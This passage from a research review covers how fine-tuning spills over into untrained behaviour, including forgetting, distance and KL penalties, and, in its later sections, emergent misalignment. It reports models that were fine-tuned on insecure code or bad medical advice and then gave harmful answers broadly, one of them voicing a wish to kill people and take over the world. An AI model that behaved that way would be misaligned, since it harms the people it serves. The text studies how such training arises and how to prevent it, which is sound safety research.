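When the groups share all six directions, they have the same distribution, so most people would call the change on B generalisation. The same mathematics describes generalisation and spillover. Whether the change is welcome depends on what the experimenter wanted, as with paraphrases and neighbouring facts in model editing.

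In another test, B had the same average as A but a larger spread, so its inputs were further from the fine-tuning examples. Spillover increased with distance, so it isn't confined to inputs that resemble the training data. But part of the increase comes from scale, because in a linear model, multiplying an input by ten also multiplies both its output and the change from fine-tuning by ten.

Awasthi and colleagues then added an L2 penalty on distance from the pretrained weights while fine-tuning the attention model on 100 examples. The weights moved substantially less, but spillover remained large when the groups overlapped heavily. This agrees with the two-weight example, but the experiment doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because it used 50 steps of Adam instead of gradient descent to convergence. They didn't test any language models, and they acknowledge that their explanation still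 needs detailed study in those models.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) provides some evidence from experiments that taught a language model new facts and tracked its accuracy on held-out facts it already knew. That accuracy peaked at about 93%. With an L2 penalty towards the starting weights, final accuracy was 80.9% on the known facts and 94.9% on the new ones. Moderate weight decay left forgetting essentially unchanged, with accuracy on the known facts ending between 78% and 82%. The best-balanced Fisher-weighted penalty gave 82.6% on known facts and 94.8% on new ones. A much stronger Fisher-weighted penalty preserved 86.9% of the known facts, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones.

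The distance limit that Zhu and colleagues used in BERT did far more to protect other facts, probably because their run without the limit had moved the weights much further than the edits required.

A penalty may also preserve more of a model's internal workings than the model's behaviour suggests. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that a small move away from θ0 was enough to suppress a behaviour, and that the task gradient kept the weights there despite an L2 penalty. The underlying representations deteriorated more slowly, and the penalty delayed or prevented their loss, while weight decay towards zero sped it up. So if a penalised model and an ordinary one both stop showing a behaviour, the experimenter should also compare how quickly each relearns it, as Jain and colleagues did with plot twists.

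### How well distance predicts forgetting

Forgetting, the loss of abilities a model had before fine-tuning, is a well-studied kind of spillover. *RL's Razor* compares how well different measures of change predict it. The experiments fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Each comparison used many training settings for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved the models' earlier abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning did.

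To search for a predictor of forgetting, the researchers used a three-layer image network that took little enough compute to train hundreds of times. They pretrained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured forgetting on the clothing. During fine-tuning, any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many output distributions were equally correct.

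Suppose the original network sees a 4 and gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. One fine-tuned network raises every even digit to 19.8% and lowers every odd one to 0.2%. Another gives 95% to the digit 0, 1% to each of the other even digits and 0.2% to each odd one. Both correctly answer with an even digit 99% of the time, but their KL divergences from the original are about 0.14 and 2.0. Supervised training in which every even image has the label 0 pushes the network towards the larger change, whereas a reward for any even digit does not.

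The researchers fitted a quadratic curve relating each measure to the amount of forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖fine-tuned) on the new task (forward KL) | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned‖original) on the new task (reverse KL) | 0.93 |
| Fisher-weighted L2 distance in weights | 0.58 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
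| L2 distance in activations | 0.55 |
| L1 distance in weights | 0.34 |

Weight distance was related to forgetting, but some runs changed the weights a lot with little forgetting, and others caused forgetting with only small changes. The Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting less well than the KL divergence on the new task, even though it used inputs from the old task and, for small updates, approximates the KL divergence on that task. Either the updates were too large for the approximation to hold, or the interactions between weights that it leaves out were important.

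All the figures in the table come from the small network. For the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71.

The researchers also trained the small network on labels drawn from the correct distribution with the lowest KL divergence from the original. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the output distribution it reaches, which supervised training can also reach with suitable labels. *RL's Razor* also proves that reinforcement learning finds the correct distribution nearest to the original in reverse KL, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

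However, the KL divergence on a new task can't determine forgetting in general. In the two-weight example, the updates (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) have the same effect on the training input but different effects on (1, 0). The strong correlation must depend on which solutions training tends to find.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a less regular relationship between forward KL and forgetting, with a Pearson correlation of r = 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles. Reinforcement learning again caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. After training on the puzzles, the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 36.4 percentage points on other tasks with supervised fine-tuning and none with reinforcement learning.

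This value isn't comparable with an R² of 0.96. Pearson's r measures how closely results follow a straight line, and Chen and colleagues calculated it across several tasks with very different scales of KL divergence. The 1-billion-parameter Llama reached a divergence of 70.6 after reinforcement learning on the puzzles and forgot nothing. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen reached only 3.0 after fine-tuning on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, but lost 14.0 points elsewhere.

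Even when the training task is the same, a higher KL divergence can also come with a smaller loss on other tasks. When the small Llama learned general knowledge from its own answers, its KL divergence was 39.3 and it lost 34.6 points on other tasks. When it learned from a larger model's answers, its divergence was higher, at 48.4, but it lost fewer points, 28.9. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) also reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though with only six runs for each combination of model and task.

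Chen and colleagues attribute the lower forgetting in reinforcement learning mainly to training on the model's own current outputs. Supervised fine-tuning also caused little forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each epoch. Removing the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference in most of their settings.

A guarantee against forgetting requires measuring the divergence on the old task. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that if the old task's reward lies between 0 and 1, the average reward can fall by at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence measured over whole responses to the old task's prompts. A divergence of 0.02 limits the fall to 0.1, while a divergence of 2 or more guarantees nothing. The bound covers only the prompts used to measure the divergence, so it can't rule out changes in untested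 behaviours.

### Why reinforcement learning seems to change few weights

If reinforcement learning changed only a small set of weights, ordinary training would already provide the kind of sparse update an L1 penalty is meant to produce. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reported that at least 68.5% of the weights stayed the same in every model it examined. Those models used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and a weight counted as unchanged if its values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001.

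*RL's Razor* traced the apparent sparsity to the number format. When the researchers repeated their training in float32, a more precise format, the models performed identically but their updates were no longer sparse. The updates also had full rank with every algorithm tested.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that in bfloat16, rounding removes any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, around 80 times the size of a typical Adam step at a learning rate of 0.000001. Many training programs keep a float32 copy of the weights in which small steps can accumulate, but the rounded value usually changes only after many steps.

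*The Path Not Taken* (2025) counted unchanged weights in a way that allows for the uneven spacing of bfloat16 numbers. Between 36% and 92% of the stored weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. This is largely because reinforcement learning uses lower learning rates.

Rounding to bfloat16 can hide small changes, so a weight that looks unchanged in a bfloat16 file may have moved during training and may still matter to the task. Rounding could also make the update from a penalised run look sparse when the penalty didn't make it sparse. To list the weights that moved, an experimenter should train in float32 and compare the float32 values.

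### Damage to internal circuits

Neither weight distance nor KL divergence shows whether the mechanisms behind an old ability have survived. *RL's Razor* partly checks this by comparing how the original and fine-tuned models' activations group passages from Wikipedia. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same grouping, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the supervised model 0.56, although both had learned the new task about equally well.

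Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked at attention heads instead. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. For each model, they trained a mask that replaces some heads' activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. They trained the mask to switch the model's answer while replacing as few heads as possible, and the selected heads formed the circuit.

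The original model's circuit had 297 attention heads, or 51.6% of the total. After supervised fine-tuning, the circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original ones. After reinforcement learning, it had about 296 heads and included 68%. The model trained with reinforcement learning also retained more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that divergence in outputs may not reliably predict internal forgetting.

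Each circuit covers about half of all the heads, so some overlap is expected by chance. A random set of 265 heads would contain about 46% of the original circuit, so the 52% overlap after supervised fine-tuning is only slightly above chance. A random set of 296 would contain about 51%, so the 68% overlap is further above chance. Training a second mask on the unchanged original model would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the masking method.

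The design also can't separate the effects of supervised training and reinforcement learning, since the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. The results suggest that further training restored part of the original circuit, but they don't show what reinforcement learning alone would have preserved. Rojas Nunez and colleagues tested only one model and left out its feedforward layers, where a distance penalty might have quite different effects.

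### Size and direction

If a model is near the minimum of its loss on an old task, a small update raises that loss by about

½‖Δ‖²κ

where κ is the curvature of the old loss in the direction of the update. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses this approximation to explain why forgetting depends on both distance and direction. In the two-weight example, let the old task be to keep the output on (1, 0) the same, with squared error as its loss. The update (0.5, 0.5) has a squared length of 0.5 and a curvature of 0.5, so the old loss rises by 0.125. The update (0, 1) is longer, but its curvature is zero and it causes no forgetting.

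An update's size is therefore informative when its direction stays fixed, since halving the update reduces this forgetting to a quarter. An experimenter who knows the highest curvature in any direction can also use size to calculate an upper limit on forgetting, though in a large model that limit is likely to be far above the actual forgetting. Size is much less useful for comparing two updates that point in different directions. *MixSD* (2026) found correlations of 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10 between squared distance and forgetting in models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using about 40 checkpoints for each. It proposes measuring whether the update points in directions to which the original model is unusually sensitive.

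Several methods constrain the direction of the update during training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) computes the gradient g of the loss on each of several small reference datasets and requires g · Δ = 0, which keeps those losses constant to a first approximation. This condition restricts the update only weakly where the original model already does well. If the two-weight model's output on (1, 0) is exactly right, the gradient of its squared error on that input is zero, so the condition allows every update, including (0.5, 0.5).

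*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) avoids this problem by protecting the outputs of each layer. It records the activations that enter a weight matrix on reference text, stacks them as the rows of a matrix H, and requires

HΔWᵀ = 0

If an update maps every activation from the protected text to zero, the weight matrix produces exactly the same outputs for those activations, however large the update is. But protecting more text leaves less room for learning. If a matrix takes 4,096 inputs and the protected text produces 4,096 linearly independent activations, only an update of zero satisfies the condition.

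Protecting a limited number of directions can work well in practice. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the method in *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) removed 95.9% of the forgetting that unconstrained fine-tuning caused. Adam-NSCL, a similar earlier method, removed 82.6% when it protected 47 directions per row of each matrix and 90.5% when it protected 259. The new method also learned more from the new data than the stronger version of Adam-NSCL did.

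A penalty can take direction into account too. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) scales the penalty on movement in LoRA's parameters by the curvature of the loss on a small sample of substitute data, and reports that this preserves earlier knowledge while the model still learns the new task well. A functional penalty takes direction into account without estimating curvature, because it responds only to movement that changes the outputs. In the language-modelling experiments of *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a KL penalty gave the least forgetting, whether it used real earlier data or text generated by the original model. An experimenter can therefore apply such a penalty without access to the pretraining data.

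These methods, like the Fisher-weighted penalty, complicate localisation, because a layer might stay unchanged only because changing it would alter the model's predictions on the reference text. The experimenter should therefore run the plain distance penalty first and, at each λ, divide the change on unrelated prompts by the change on the task. If this ratio falls as λ rises, the penalty is removing weight changes that affected unrelated prompts and that the task didn't need. If it stays the same or rises, a stronger penalty won't separate the two effects, and the next step is to constrain the direction of the update.

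For the university model, the experimenter could protect the original model's outputs on requests for history essays. If the model still learns to answer with only city names and its essays keep their usual length, the short essays were a side effect of the solution that the distance penalty favoured. If it can no longer learn the short answers, the two behaviours may depend on the same features, or the constraint may have protected more directions than necessary to preserve the essays. Protecting fewer directions and training again would help distinguish these explanations.

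## Emergent misalignment and the size of the update

Emergent misalignment is a serious side effect of fine-tuning, in which a model trained on harmful examples from one narrow domain also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to that domain. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, recount that the model expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world in reply to unrelated questions.

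*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a more familiar problem, in which fine-tuning makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. An emergently misaligned model volunteers harmful answers to harmless questions. A rank-one LoRA update can be enough to cause emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the first results came out found them highly unexpected.

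Fine-tuning can fit the same training data with a narrow solution, which changes behaviour only in the trained domain, or a general solution, which changes it everywhere. The available measurements suggest that a penalty on distance from the original weights favours the general solution, even though that solution changes more of the model's behaviour.

### Training a narrow solution

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why training so consistently produces the general solution. The detailed results below come from an earlier research update on the work, published in 2025.

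A chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice in about 60% of its answers to medical questions, and it gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

The first attempt at a narrow solution mixed in good advice from other domains. The model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment reached 0% only when the bad advice was diluted 1:12, because the model then learned almost nothing from it and gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

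They then added a functional penalty:

L = L_medical + λ_KL · KL_other

L_medical is the usual loss on the bad medical advice, and KL_other is the KL divergence between the original chat model and the fine-tuned one on text from other domains. GPT-4o generated that text after being given each medical question with its good and bad answers and asked for a close parallel in another domain, such as finance. The penalty covers both the good and the bad answers. Including the bad ones probably matters, because a generally misaligned model would assign bad financial advice a higher probability than the original model does, and the penalty discourages that change.

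With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general evaluation questions. The model can therefore represent a narrow solution, in which it gives bad medical advice without broader misalignment, but ordinary training doesn't find it.

Soligo and colleagues also got narrow solutions by training for many epochs on very few examples (about 4 for a rank-one LoRA and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 one). These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

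### How the two solutions differ

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a steering vector, a rank-one LoRA and a rank-32 LoRA. All three acted on layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

The first comparison concerned efficiency, meaning how low the training loss gets for an update of a given size. The researchers scaled each finished update by a range of factors and measured the loss on the bad medical advice each time. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than the general solution's. The general solution was therefore more efficient, although fitting the medical data did not require misalignment elsewhere.

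The second comparison concerned stability. They replaced each set of trained parameters x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is random noise perpendicular to x. If y has the same length as x, the total length stays the same and ε sets how much of it is noise. At ε = 0.6, for example, x′ contains 80% of the original parameters and noise 60% as long. For every form of update and every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

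Part of this difference may come from the size of the solutions. The noise is proportional to the length of x, so a narrow solution 1.5 times as long as the general one receives noise 1.5 times as large. In a quadratic approximation, this raises the loss 2.25 times as much even if the curvature is the same. Adding noise of the same absolute size to both solutions would show whether the narrow one is in a more sharply curved region.

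In the third test, they trained a narrow solution, then removed the KL term and continued training on the bad medical advice. With only the medical loss, both the steering vector and the LoRA updates reverted to the general solution. Conversely, adding the KL term to a generally misaligned model eventually produced the narrow solution. They don't find this surprising, since the term pushes strongly against the general solution.

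Measured in weights, the general solution is closer to the chat model than the narrow one is, but its outputs differ more from the chat model's, which bears on the choice between weight and functional penalties. Its KL divergence from the chat model was about twice the narrow solution's, on medical questions as well as general ones. A gap is expected in other domains, because the narrow solution's training penalised divergence there, but it didn't penalise divergence on medical questions. The published paper also reports that general misalignment has more influence than narrow misalignment on the model's predictions for pretraining text.

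### Misalignment hidden by a small update

Some models only appeared to be narrow. With a weaker KL term, a fine-tuned model could give 0% misaligned answers to general questions and still become generally misaligned when Soligo and colleagues scaled up its update. The update already contained the general direction, but too little of it to affect the answers. With a stronger KL term, Soligo and colleagues found no misalignment when they scaled up the update, and they used only those models in the comparisons above.

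As in the earlier example, the answers might change only once an internal score has risen by 1. An update that raises the score by 0.6 on general questions would then look narrow, because the answers to those questions would not change. Doubling the update would reveal the misalignment.

Scaling up the finished update is an especially important check for a weight-distance penalty, which shrinks updates by design. A penalised model might pass every behavioural test because its general misalignment has fallen just below the level the tests can detect. The experimenter can multiply the update by 1.5, 2 and 3 and repeat the evaluation each time. Large enough factors also damage coherence, so the experimenter should scale an update from fine-tuning on good medical advice by the same factors and discard any factor at which that model also fails.

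### What a weight-distance penalty should favour

Let g(ρ) be the lowest medical loss among general solutions of norm ρ, and n(ρ) the lowest among narrow solutions of that norm. If g(ρ) is below n(ρ) at every norm, then the minimum of g(ρ) + (λ/2)ρ² is below the minimum of n(ρ) + (λ/2)ρ² for every λ. A squared distance penalty of any strength would then favour the general solution.

Suppose the general solution reaches a loss of 1.2 at norm 2 and the narrow solution reaches a loss of 1.3 at norm 3. Without a penalty, the general solution's loss is lower by 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.45, so the totals are 1.40 and 1.75 and the difference grows to 0.35.

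The penalty would also work against a KL term. If the general solution's divergence on other domains is higher by 0.5, a KL strength above 0.2 is enough to make the narrow solution better when there is no distance penalty. With the distance penalty, it has to exceed 0.7. (These figures treat the two solutions as fixed, whereas training would adjust both.)

This is a prediction, because Soligo and colleagues rescaled finished updates and did not train with a weight-distance penalty. Rescaling covers only points on the line between the original weights and one finished solution. Penalised training could leave that line and find a smaller narrow solution in a different direction, so the measured curves are only upper limits on g and n. The experiments also confined each update to one layer. If every layer could change, a smaller update might be enough to restrict the bad advice to medical questions.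 An L1 penalty might rank the solutions differently, since an update can have a large norm and still change few weights.

The prediction is about which solution fine-tuning reaches, so general misalignment should be compared between models that give bad medical advice at the same rate. As in the earlier two-weight example, a stronger penalty may reduce general misalignment only because the model has learned less.

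When λ is very large, an experimenter can approximate the penalised solution without training, because the update is approximately −∇L/λ, where ∇L is the gradient of the medical loss at the original weights. They could compute this gradient over the whole dataset, scale up the resulting update until the model starts giving bad medical advice, and count the misaligned answers to general questions. If the model has become broadly misaligned, the update under the strongest penalties already points towards the general solution. If the model becomes incoherent before it gives bad medical advice, the linear approximation has broken down too early and the test is inconclusive.

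### Shorter training and lower learning rates

No published experiment appears to have varied an L2 penalty or weight decay and measured emergent misalignment. The nearest evidence comes from Schreiber and Goldstein, who stopped training early or lowered the learning rate, which usually keeps a model closer to its original weights, but they didn't measure the distance.

Researchers used rank-32 LoRA to fine-tune 12 open models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They trained a second copy of each model on secure code and counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the insecure copy scored significantly worse on 240 prompts about subjects such as deception, power and violence. They repeated this with two random seeds. Two of the 12 models were misaligned with both seeds, and three more were misaligned with one.

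In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last saved checkpoint at which the difference was not yet significant. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, this checkpoint was step 8 of 40, and the model had learned 93.3% of the task. GPT-4o's checkpoints are not accessible, so the researchers instead trained it once at 0.03 times the default learning rate. It kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the alignment gap between the insecure and secure copies shrank by 76.5%.

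The prediction could still hold even though smaller updates kept most of the task and avoided most of the misalignment, because a difference that isn't significant may still be present. The general direction could have been growing from the start and become visible only once the update was large enough, as in the apparently narrow models above. Scaling up the update from the safe checkpoint would help show whether the model learned the general direction late or had already begun learning it before the misalignment became visible.

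Training on bad medical advice gave a different result. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task, and none could keep 90% of its task performance without the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to overlap between the training data and the evaluation, because reckless advice to patients is close to questions about harm and safety. Soligo and colleagues also used this kind of data, so on the kind of data the prediction is based on, staying close to the original weights didn't separate learning the task from becoming misaligned.

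Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to help either. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate to try to reach a different minimum. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better general alignment than the other. The largest difference between such runs was small and shrank roughly as a power law as they evaluated more answers, which suggests that much of it was sampling noise. In most of their comparisons across models and datasets, misalignment rose as the training loss fell.

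Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or several minima that all cause emergent misalignment. They also looked only for better-aligned runs with similar or lower loss, so they would have missed the narrow solution described above, which has a higher training loss than the general one. The result agrees with the efficiency measurements, but it doesn't show that narrow solutions are rare.

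### Penalising change on the training data

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) tested two functional penalties that need no text from other domains. One is the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the harmful training data. The other is LDIFS, a feature-distance penalty by Mukhoti and colleagues that sums the squared changes in activations at every fifth layer.

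They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples of each. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of misaligned answers to general questions and the second is the share in the trained domain. The KL strength is 0.1 and the LDIFS strength is 1.

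| Training data | No penalty | KL penalty | LDIFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% / 51.6% | 0.4% / 25.7% | 3.6% / 53.0% |
| Legal | 25.3% / 22.7% | 2.2% / 8.7% | 26.8% / 22.0% |
| Medical | 19.8% / 51.7% | 1.6% / 35.8% | 20.2% / 51.3% |
| Security | 26.3% / 16.8% | 2.0% / 6.6% | 24.4% / 17.7% |

(The general figure can exceed the narrow one because incoherent answers don't count as misaligned. Without a penalty, 44% of the model's answers in the security domain were incoherent.)

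The KL penalty removed 91 to 92% of the general misalignment but also 31 to 62% of the narrow misalignment. Similarly, in a version of the model with 32 billion parameters, it reduced general misalignment on medical data from 35.4% to 2.5% and narrow misalignment from 64.3% to 37.7%.

This penalty hinders narrow learning just as a KL penalty on the university questions themselves would hinder the change to bare city names. Kaczér and colleagues show the problem more clearly with a harmless task, arithmetic in which the operators have swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the three versions with swapped operators, but fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached only 0 or 1%. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on questions about Faroese texts (44.6% with it, 41.6% without), so how much it hinders learning depends on how far the outputs have to move.

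At lower strengths, the KL penalty reduced general misalignment more than narrow misalignment. On code, a strength of 0.03 reduced general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and left narrow misalignment at 50.2%. On medical data, the same strength cut general misalignment by about half, to 10.3%, with no loss of narrow misalignment. This fits the finding that the general solution changes the outputs about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions, so a penalty on those outputs alone would somewhat favour the narrow solution. The evidence is tentative because each figure comes from a single run and coherence also changed.

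However, Kaczér and colleagues had to raise the penalty strength to 0.3 to eliminate general misalignment on medical data, and this left only 6.6% narrow misalignment. Soligo and colleagues kept up to 65% narrow misalignment by measuring the divergence on other domains. The models, data and judges differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large and in the expected direction.

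LDIFS had almost no effect on either kind of misalignment, even though Kaczér and colleagues varied its strength by a factor of 100. The penalty was probably too weak to matter at any strength they tried. If it had held the activations in place, the model should have had more difficulty learning the bad advice, and it didn't. The result therefore doesn't show that feature distance is the wrong thing to penalise.

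Their runs also included weight decay, which pulls a LoRA model towards its original weights, but the coefficient was always 0.01. With a learning rate of at most 0.0001 and about 340 steps, this would shrink the update by less than 0.1% over the whole run, which is too little to test a distance penalty.

Their best results came from changing the data. Adding 5% of ordinary instruction-following examples to the medical data reduced general misalignment to 4.4% and left narrow misalignment at 52.0%. General misalignment fell to 1.5% when they left out refusals and chose examples that were much less likely under a deliberately misaligned model than under the aligned one. This seems to conflict with the results of Soligo and colleagues, whose data mixing failed even though they diluted the bad advice far more. The results may differ because the examples added here were much more varied than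 parallel advice in a few other domains. The general direction may also have still been present but suppressed. Scaling up these updates would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why the general solution might fit better

A model that always gives bad advice is plausibly simpler than one that gives it only on medical questions. It is less clear why the first model should have a lower loss on medical questions, where both are supposed to do the same thing. Discussion of the results has produced two main explanations.

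One is that the narrow model has to classify questions as medical or not, and sometimes gets this wrong. Cross-entropy loss is high for such mistakes. Suppose the general model gives each token of bad advice a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.6 when it correctly classifies the question as medical, for a loss of 0.51, but only 0.001 when it doesn't, for a loss of 6.9. If it misclassifies 5% of the medical questions, its average loss is 0.83, which is higher than the general model's even though its loss is lower on the other 95%. It would need to misclassify fewer than about 3% to have a lower average loss.

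One objection to this explanation is that language models are very good at recognising medical text. In doubtful cases, a model could also treat the question as medical, which would not increase its training loss and would be unlikely to lead it to praise dictators. The objection doesn't rule out a weaker version of the explanation, in which a complicated rule may pass through many bad versions during training before it works well, while a simple one is useful almost at once.

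Soligo and colleagues found a narrow version of the steering vector, even though the vector is the same for every input and so can't detect medical questions. The later layers of the original model must already respond to that vector differently on medical text. At least in that case, training only had to find a direction that made use of this existing difference, without building a detector for medical questions.

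The other explanation is that a general change of character is easier to learn than a conditional rule. The chat model already has a concept of a harmful or malicious assistant, and strengthening that concept makes bad medical advice more likely, along with other harmful behaviour. GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so a short description of a character might account for most of the data. A rule that applies only to medical questions would need the same description plus a condition.

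There is some evidence that different harmful datasets lead to the same change. Soligo and colleagues found that different misaligned models converge on the same direction in their activations. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* reports that the weight updates from different harmful tasks were also similar, with relatively high cosine similarities and shared low-dimensional subspaces. Models whose weights lay between those of two such fine-tuned models were still coherent and broadly misaligned.

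If two updates have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, their average is 13% shorter than either. The last result therefore shows that a shorter update, with less of what is specific to each dataset, can still be broadly misaligned. One would expect this if a distance penalty kept the shared change and removed the rest, but interpolation cannot replace penalised training as a test of that idea.

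In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that complicates both explanations. They created harmful datasets for every combination of three domains (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), trained a model on each combination and tested it on all of them. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another domain than to another task in the same domain. So a model trained on bad medical advice would tend to give bad financial advice more readily than it would write misleading medical summaries.

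This is consistent with models failing to learn a condition based on the domain, and fits less well with a malicious character that behaves the same way everywhere. However, a request for a summary leaves less room for a coherent harmful answer than a request for advice, and prompts that a judge model rated as leaving more room had higher rates of misalignment.

Askin and colleagues found the same pattern in a small transformer trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task had two valid answers, which they labelled "aligned" and "misaligned" although neither was better. Fine-tuning the model on "misaligned" answers in one domain led it to give them in other domains too, particularly for the same task. The model had no concept of malice, so answers can spread across domains without one. Such a concept may still be needed to explain why fine-tuning on bad medical advice leads to sexism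 or threats.

Several experiments could separate the two explanations further. If the general solution's advantage comes from the narrow model's errors in recognising medical questions, the narrow model's extra loss should be concentrated in a few training examples, and capping the loss on each example should remove the advantage. Starting all medical questions with one phrase and all other questions in the KL data with another should also remove it, because the model could then easily tell them apart. If the advantage comes from an existing character, it should survive both changes, but weaken when the model has to learn an arbitrary habit that fits no natural character, such as recommending odd-numbered doses.

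A third explanation, which has a different implication for distance penalties, is that fine-tuning may erode the safety training that the chat model received after pretraining. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more (r = −0.60), as erosion would suggest, although they caution that these models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pretrained models from before safety training. The two groups' scores on individual questions were only modestly correlated, at about 0.3 on average, and usually differed in level, so a simple return to the pretrained model can't fully explain the misalignment.

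If emergent misalignment is mainly caused by erosion of the earlier alignment training, penalising distance from the aligned model's weights should reduce it, as it sometimes reduces other kinds of forgetting. If the main cause is that general misalignment fits the data with the smallest change to the weights, the same penalty should either have no effect on which solution training finds or make the misaligned one more likely.

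### Testing the prediction directly

The experimenter would fine-tune a chat model on bad medical advice with an L2 penalty at several strengths, including zero, and measure how often it gives bad advice on held-out medical questions and misaligned answers to general ones. The experimenter would then compare each penalised model with a checkpoint from the unpenalised run that gives bad medical advice at the same rate. The prediction is that the penalised model will give misaligned answers to general questions at least as often as that checkpoint. A clearly lower rate that persists when the experimenter scales up the update would count against this prediction.

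A second set of runs would combine the distance penalty with a KL term on other domains. If the general solution requires a smaller change to the weights than the narrow one, a stronger distance penalty should require a stronger KL term to keep the model narrow. Some runs could usefully start from a finished narrow solution, with the KL term removed, to test whether a penalty on distance from the original weights makes the model revert faster.

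The controls matter because emergent misalignment can depend on superficial features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that seemed to recover from misalignment after a few good examples. Most of that effect came from differences in response length, and it disappeared once the lengths matched. The good and bad advice should therefore be similar in length. Each penalty strength also needs a model trained on good medical advice, and the evaluation should measure coherence and general ability so that a damaged model isn't mistaken for an aligned or a misaligned one.
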